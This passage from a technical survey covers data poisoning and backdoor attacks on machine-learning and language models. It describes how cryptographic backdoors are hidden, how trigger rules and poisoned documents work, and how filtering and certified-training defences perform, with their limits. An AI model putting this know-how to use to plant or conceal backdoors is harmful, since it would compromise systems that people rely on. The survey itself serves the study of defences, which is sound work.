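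Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule checked whether the number at a single secret position in a list of 16 was in the upper half of its range. A harder rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Three other rules came from published attacks. The attacker fine-tuned each model with 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender fine-tuned another copy on 10,000 labelled examples to recognise triggered inputs. Each score below is the mean of the accuracies on triggered and untriggered inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

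| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the secret weights, the attacker's models memorised their own training examples without learning the rule, scoring 82–87% on those examples but no better than guessing on new inputs.

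The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of triggered inputs, correctly labelled. Obtaining that sample is the hard part, because a model with a well-hidden backdoor may never show the backdoor behaviour in ordinary use. For a fixed phrase like the one in the 250 gibberish documents, working out the rule from examples would be easy. Finding even one of those documents among 100 million is much harder, and a defender who already had all of them could simply delete them.

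Kaneko tried to obtain examples with Piccolo, a method that searches a model for likely triggers. Each trigger consisted of one or more strings that all had to appear together. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when correct labels were supplied in advance. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's exact response, which a real defender might not know.

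The theorem excludes attacks in which the poisoned examples come from a different distribution than the triggered test inputs. It therefore doesn't cover the number lists that taught a model to answer in German, or correctly labelled images that the attacker has optimised to resemble a target in the network's internal representations.

Finding and removing poisoned examples doesn't address the case where the attacker trains the model for someone else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that such an attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor. In the paper's first construction, the attacker adds a component to the finished model that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only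 queries the model can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might notice the added component.

The paper's second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple models that use random features. The attacker trains on clean data with the correct algorithm, so a filter has no poisoned examples to remove. The backdoor comes from replacing the random numbers with specially chosen ones. Telling these apart from real random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

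Kaneko's result explains why this attacker cannot plant the backdoor through labels, since learning to recognise valid signatures from examples would amount to breaking the signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the trainer to use random numbers from a trusted source, or to prove that the numbers were chosen honestly. The signature backdoor can survive further training.

### A few verified examples

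If a defender can confirm even a few poisoned examples, finding the rest may become much easier. *SAGE* uses 22 verified images from a CIFAR-10 training set, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns each image into a vector. The filter then gives image i a score,

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)

where the sums run over the verified images, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between images i and j, and gⱼ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones. The number τ sets how much the most similar images dominate. The filter removes every image with a score of at least 0.5. It trains nothing on the 22 images, so it can't overfit them.

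The first tests used three targeted clean-label attacks, each of which slightly altered 500 of the 50,000 training images. On average, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 in every setting. It removed 1.5–2% of the training set, and between a third and half of the removed images were clean. The filter cut the success rate of two of the attacks from 75–100% without a defence to 5% or less. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

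Backdoors with correct labels were harder to stop. In these tests 1% of the training set was poisoned, all in one class, and the attack success rates were:

| Attack | No filter | SPECTRE | *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

The three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison instead of picking them at random. SPECTRE had almost no effect on the first attack, although it had removed nearly all the poison in Hayase and colleagues' tests with mislabeled examples.

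The filter wrongly removed about 200 images when the clean examples came from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random, probably because some classes then had too few verified images for comparison.

The defender still has to find the first two poisoned images, and inspecting images by eye is unlikely to be enough. *SAGE* cites earlier work in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. The defender might instead get the two images from an investigation after an attack. Even then, two examples from one attack probably provide little information about a second attack on another class.

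## Training methods that guarantee a prediction

Certified training methods limit how much a small number of training examples can affect a prediction. Unlike filtering, they don't depend on finding the poisoned examples. Each prediction comes with a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction cannot change unless an attacker corrupts more than a stated number of training examples.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

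In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each part and predict the class that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or deleting one example never moves another to a different part. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of parts and takes the remainder. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

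An inserted or deleted example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives any combination of up to

(a − b)/2

insertions and deletions, rounded down. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so if that is the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller.

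Suppose 250 models cast 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. If 45 votes move from "cat" to "dog", both classes have 105, and "cat" still wins if it has the lower class number. In that case the certificate covers 45 inserted or deleted examples. Otherwise it covers 44. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can change two votes, so in either case the certificate covers 22 altered examples.

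The proof also holds when the training set is already poisoned. If an attacker has added no more examples than the certificate allows, the model makes the same prediction it would have made if trained on the clean data, though that prediction may be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

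### The cost in accuracy

Each model sees only a small part of the data, which lowers clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi report these results, where the last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified:

| Dataset | Parts | Average images per part | Clean accuracy | Certified changes for half the test images |
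|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | Fewer than half correct |

The 509 changes on MNIST are about 0.85% of the training set, but nine changes on CIFAR-10 are 0.018%. On CIFAR-10, even the 50-part version falls well short of the 85.75% accuracy that Inception reached with all the true labels.

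Using more parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but it makes the models agree less. With 250 parts, the average CIFAR-10 model is right only 35% of the time. The method certifies more test images with 50 parts than with 250 when the attack is small, but against 20 changes it certifies 19.4% with 50 parts and 34.0% with 250.

Partitioning lowers accuracy especially when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of a graph dataset into 100 parts cut clean accuracy to just over 20%. Training the models on unlabelled data as well generally restored it to 70–80%. When the attacker could also change the links in the graph, only about ten parts were practical, and the method could certify hardly any predictions against even one change.

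### Reusing each example

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates by giving each example to several models. They split the data into smaller pieces, trained d times as many models, and gave each piece to d of them. Each model still trained on the same amount of data, and each example still reached the same share of the models.

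The gain comes from checking how those d models vote. Suppose a poisoned example reaches four models, of which two vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for another class. If the attacker switches all four to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes. A calculation that ignored the current votes would have to assume 8. The certificate adds up these losses for the pieces where an attack would reduce the lead most.

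On CIFAR-10, with the equivalent of 50 parts and d = 32, the share of test images certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 70%, but the method needed 1,600 models instead of 50. With 250 parts and d = 16, the share certified against 20 changes rose from 34.0% to 37.6%.

These figures assume the attacker can choose different poison for every test image, but a single poisoned dataset may not be able to change all the vulnerable predictions at once. With 50 ordinary parts and one inserted or deleted example, 67.85% of predictions are correct and individually certified, but overall accuracy cannot fall below 68.79%.

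### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The same three researchers also asked how much poison any method could tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider one test input at a time. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs n₀ clean examples to classify that input correctly with some fixed probability, such as 75%. Their conjecture is that in a training set of n examples, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any learner to guessing by inserting and deleting a number of examples of order

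n/n₀

The tolerable fraction of bad examples is then about 1/n₀ regardless of dataset size, so the tolerable number grows with the dataset. Intuitively, if one example in n₀ is bad, a random sample of n₀ examples, just enough to learn from, contains one bad example on average.

The clearest case is a memorisation task with, say, 10,000 unrelated inputs, each with its own label. A learner needs about 10,000 random examples to have a good chance of seeing a given input. In a training set of a million, that input appears about 100 times, so an attacker can remove all evidence of its label by changing about 100 examples. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this task and for a simpler one in which each class has exactly one input.

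The paper also presents Gaussian classes as a proved case, but the argument seems to have a gap. For K classes, where Δ measures how easily one can tell the two nearest apart, it shows that a learner needs at least about K/Δ clean examples and that corrupting a fraction Δ/K of the training data defeats any learner. These results match the conjecture only if K/Δ examples are also enough to learn from, which the paper doesn't prove.

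That match can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose 51% of the labels for an input are "1" and 49% are "0". A learner needs about 1,100 labels to identify the more common one with 75% probability. Among a million labels, "1" leads by 20,000, so an attacker must add about 20,000 "0" labels to produce a tie. This is more than 20 times n/n₀, and the ratio grows as the labels become more evenly split. The conjecture therefore seems to need a restriction on label noise.

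Where the conjecture holds, partitioning is close to the best possible defence. If each part has about n₀ examples, there are n/n₀ models and most of them vote correctly, so the certificate is a fixed share of n/n₀. A larger certificate therefore requires learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues reduced the data needed by distorting the training images in more varied ways. On CIFAR-10, each model reached the same accuracy with half the data, which allowed twice as many parts and roughly doubled the certified attack size. On a set of traffic signs, the certified attack size more than tripled.

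The conjecture applies to attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, because the poison for one test input may not work together with the poison for another.

### Limits from learning theory

Learning theory also gives limits that no training method can beat. In the malicious-noise model, which Kearns and Li studied in 1993, an attacker replaces a random fraction ε of the training examples but doesn't aim at a particular test input. No learner can then guarantee an error below

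ε/(1 − ε)

To see why, suppose two classifiers disagree on only one kind of input, which makes up a share e of the clean data. If a fraction ε of the training set is corrupted, clean examples of that kind make up (1 − ε)e of the set. If the attacker adds equally many with the opposite label, no one can tell from the data which classifier is right. The attacker can add that many when ε = (1 − ε)e, so the limit is e = ε/(1 − ε). This is about 1.01% when 1% of the data is corrupted and 11.1% when 10% is.

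An attacker who knows the test input can do more. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that the best achievable error is then of order

VC·ε

where VC is again the VC dimension. This assumes that some classifier of the given type labels all the clean data correctly.

For example, suppose a training set of 100,000 examples includes ten rare kinds of input, with 100 examples of each, and the classifier can label each kind independently. The attacker can corrupt 100 examples, so ε is 0.1%. Without knowing the test input, the attacker can relabel every example of one kind and cause errors on 0.1% of inputs. An attacker who knows the test input can always relabel the kind it belongs to, so all ten kinds, or 1% of inputs, are vulnerable. A linear classifier with 3,072 input dimensions has a VC dimension of about 3,000, so in the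 worst case, corrupting a few in every 10,000 examples is enough to make the guarantee useless.

Both limits depend on the fraction of corrupted examples. Hanneke and colleagues note that earlier work building on partitioning had shown that error can still fall to zero as the dataset grows, provided the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly. A fixed number of poisoned examples therefore cannot keep an ideal learner's error from falling to zero in this setting, even though a few hundred documents were enough to poison ordinary language-model training.

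The limit is higher when no classifier fits the clean data perfectly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that the unavoidable extra error is then of order √(VC·ε), up to logarithmic factors. With a VC dimension of 10 and ε = 0.1%, this error is about 10%, compared with 1% in the noise-free case.

Reaching this limit requires a learner that makes some random choices. When the labels for an input are almost evenly split, a deterministic learner must switch its prediction at some exact count, so an attacker who knows the correct answer for the test input can push the count to the wrong side with only a few changes. A randomised learner can shift its probabilities gradually, so a small change in the count has only a small effect. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that this protection is possible even if the attacker sees the random numbers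 in advance.

### Certificates against changed labels

A defender can often prove more by assuming that the attacker changes only labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an imaginary vote. For a two-class problem, flip each training label with probability q, train a classifier and record its prediction, then repeat this for every possible pattern of flips. If a share p of the resulting vote goes to the winner, the prediction cannot change under r adversarial flips as long as

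r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q)))

If two training sets differ in a few labels, the random flips make them hard to tell apart, so the votes they produce must also be similar. A higher flip probability q makes the datasets more alike but the classifiers less accurate.

With q = 30% and p = 99%, the formula certifies four flips. Certifying 100 flips at q = 10% would require the losing share of the vote to be below about 10⁻¹⁵³, which is too small to measure by training classifiers on random samples. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier with squared loss on fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote mathematically without random sampling. The features must be learned without the suspect labels, for example from another dataset or by training without labels.

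On CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier's predictions for half the test images were guaranteed to stay the same if up to 175 training labels were flipped. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs, a simple attack could change over 99% of an undefended network's predictions with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed classifier's predictions were both correct and guaranteed against 23 flips for 81.3% of test images.

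Levine and Feizi got better results with partitioning under the same assumption. All their models share features learned from the unlabelled images, and each model uses only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, they certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flips. Clean accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 44.5% when the attacker could also change images. For the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, close to the two-class limit of half the labels.

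Exact certificates are possible for very wide networks in the lazy regime. With squared loss and an initial output of zero, such a network's output is

f(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ

where the neural tangent kernel fixes the weights wᵢ and the labels yᵢ do not affect them. Flipping a label reverses its contribution. If the output is 0.60 and the three largest positive contributions are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, flipping two labels lowers the output by at most 0.44, while flipping three lowers it by 0.62 and reverses the prediction. The certificate is therefore exactly two.

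*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) used the same kernel to derive exact certificates for single predictions and for a whole test set at once, and evaluated them on graph networks. Like other proofs about lazy networks, these may not apply to networks that learn features.

Partition certificates assume that one flipped label is always enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. If some models can provably withstand several flips, an attacker needs more flips to change each of those models' votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains tighter partition certificates and finds that a few large parts can do better than many small ones.

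Smoothing can also give guarantees against attackers who change more than labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines training on random subsets with adding noise to the training inputs, the labels and the test input. Several older certificates are special cases of this framework.

### Tracking every possible weight

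*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses ordinary training, whereas the methods above replace it or assume a simplified network. For each weight, the method keeps an interval that contains every value the weight could have under any allowed attack. At every training step, it works out the largest and smallest possible gradients and widens the interval to account for them. After training, a prediction is certified if every combination of weights within the intervals gives the same class.

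These intervals can grow even when the real effect of the poison shrinks. For example, with a single weight θ, loss ½(θ − x)² and learning rate 0.1, any difference between two training runs shrinks by 10% with each further step on the same clean data. But the interval method treats the weight and its gradient as independent. It combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient and the highest weight with the lowest gradient, so the interval widens by 10% at each step. After 100 steps, the interval is almost 14,000 times its original width, although the real difference has almost disappeared.

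Useful bounds often require large batches or short training runs. Sosnin and colleagues found that the bounds loosen as networks become wider or deeper. They assume an attacker who can corrupt a set number of examples in each batch, which may add up to many more across the dataset. If the corrupted examples can take any value, training must clip the gradients.

On MNIST with label flips, the method certified more predictions than Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothing when few labels were flipped, but it never did better than partitioning. It needs much less compute than partitioning, however. Training usually takes less than twice as long as normal, while the partitioned classifier in the comparison used 3,000 models. The method can also help with fine-tuning a small part of a network. In a test on retinal scans with 6,000 images per batch, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original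 model's until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) replaces loose intervals with an exact optimisation problem. Such problems are generally hard to solve for large networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) suggests combining gradient tracking with voting, since the two are complementary.

### Easy and hard targets

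Certificates and the success of real attacks both vary between test inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked 100 aeroplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set, trying to make a network misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The attacks slightly altered 1% of the training images without changing their labels. The average success rate over eight training runs was 78.9%. About 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded in every run, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

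The researchers could partly predict these differences from training on clean data. They trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each and measured how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47.3% of the time for the 50 aeroplanes with the highest scores, compared with 93.8% for the 50 with the lowest. The gap may be exaggerated, because a network trained without poison already gives some low-scoring images the attacker's label.

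The difference was clearer with less poison. For dog images, the success rates with 1% poison were 96.3% for the high-scoring group and 98.8% for the low-scoring group. With 0.1% poison, they were 26.3% and 66.2%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training images each, the score did not reliably predict which images were vulnerable.

A partition certificate measures something similar, since images that many separately trained models classify correctly have a large vote gap. Unlike Xu and colleagues' score, it gives a guarantee, but only against much smaller attacks. Altering 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, counts as 100 changes (two per image), while a certificate from 50 parts can cover at most 25 changes.

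### Certificates for language models

None of these methods yet gives a useful certificate for pretraining a large language model. Label-only certificates don't apply, because a poisoned document corrupts the inputs too. The bounds from gradient tracking become too loose in deep networks over long training runs.

Partitioning could work in principle if a defender trained a model on each part of the data and had the models vote on the next token. To certify a token against 250 added documents, the defender would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Souly and colleagues' largest training set has 260 billion tokens, so each model would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters, whereas Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the whole set. The defender would also have to run all 501 models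 for every token.

This drawback comes from assuming that one poisoned document can control a model's vote. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 were not enough. If an attacker needed 250 documents per model, splitting the data into five parts would raise the total to 750, enough to control three of the five models. An attacker who inserted 250 documents without planning for the split would get only about 50 into each part. Five parts might therefore stop the known attack, but they would not rule out one that needs fewer documents.

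Certificates are closer to practical use in fine-tuning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) develops them for text generation, including guarantees against specific harmful changes to the output. By its measure, supervised fine-tuning is substantially more robust than direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning only part of the model makes the method faster but weakens the guarantee. A certificate for the fine-tuning data cannot rule out a backdoor from pretraining, and if the voting models all start from the same poisoned base model, they may share its backdoor.
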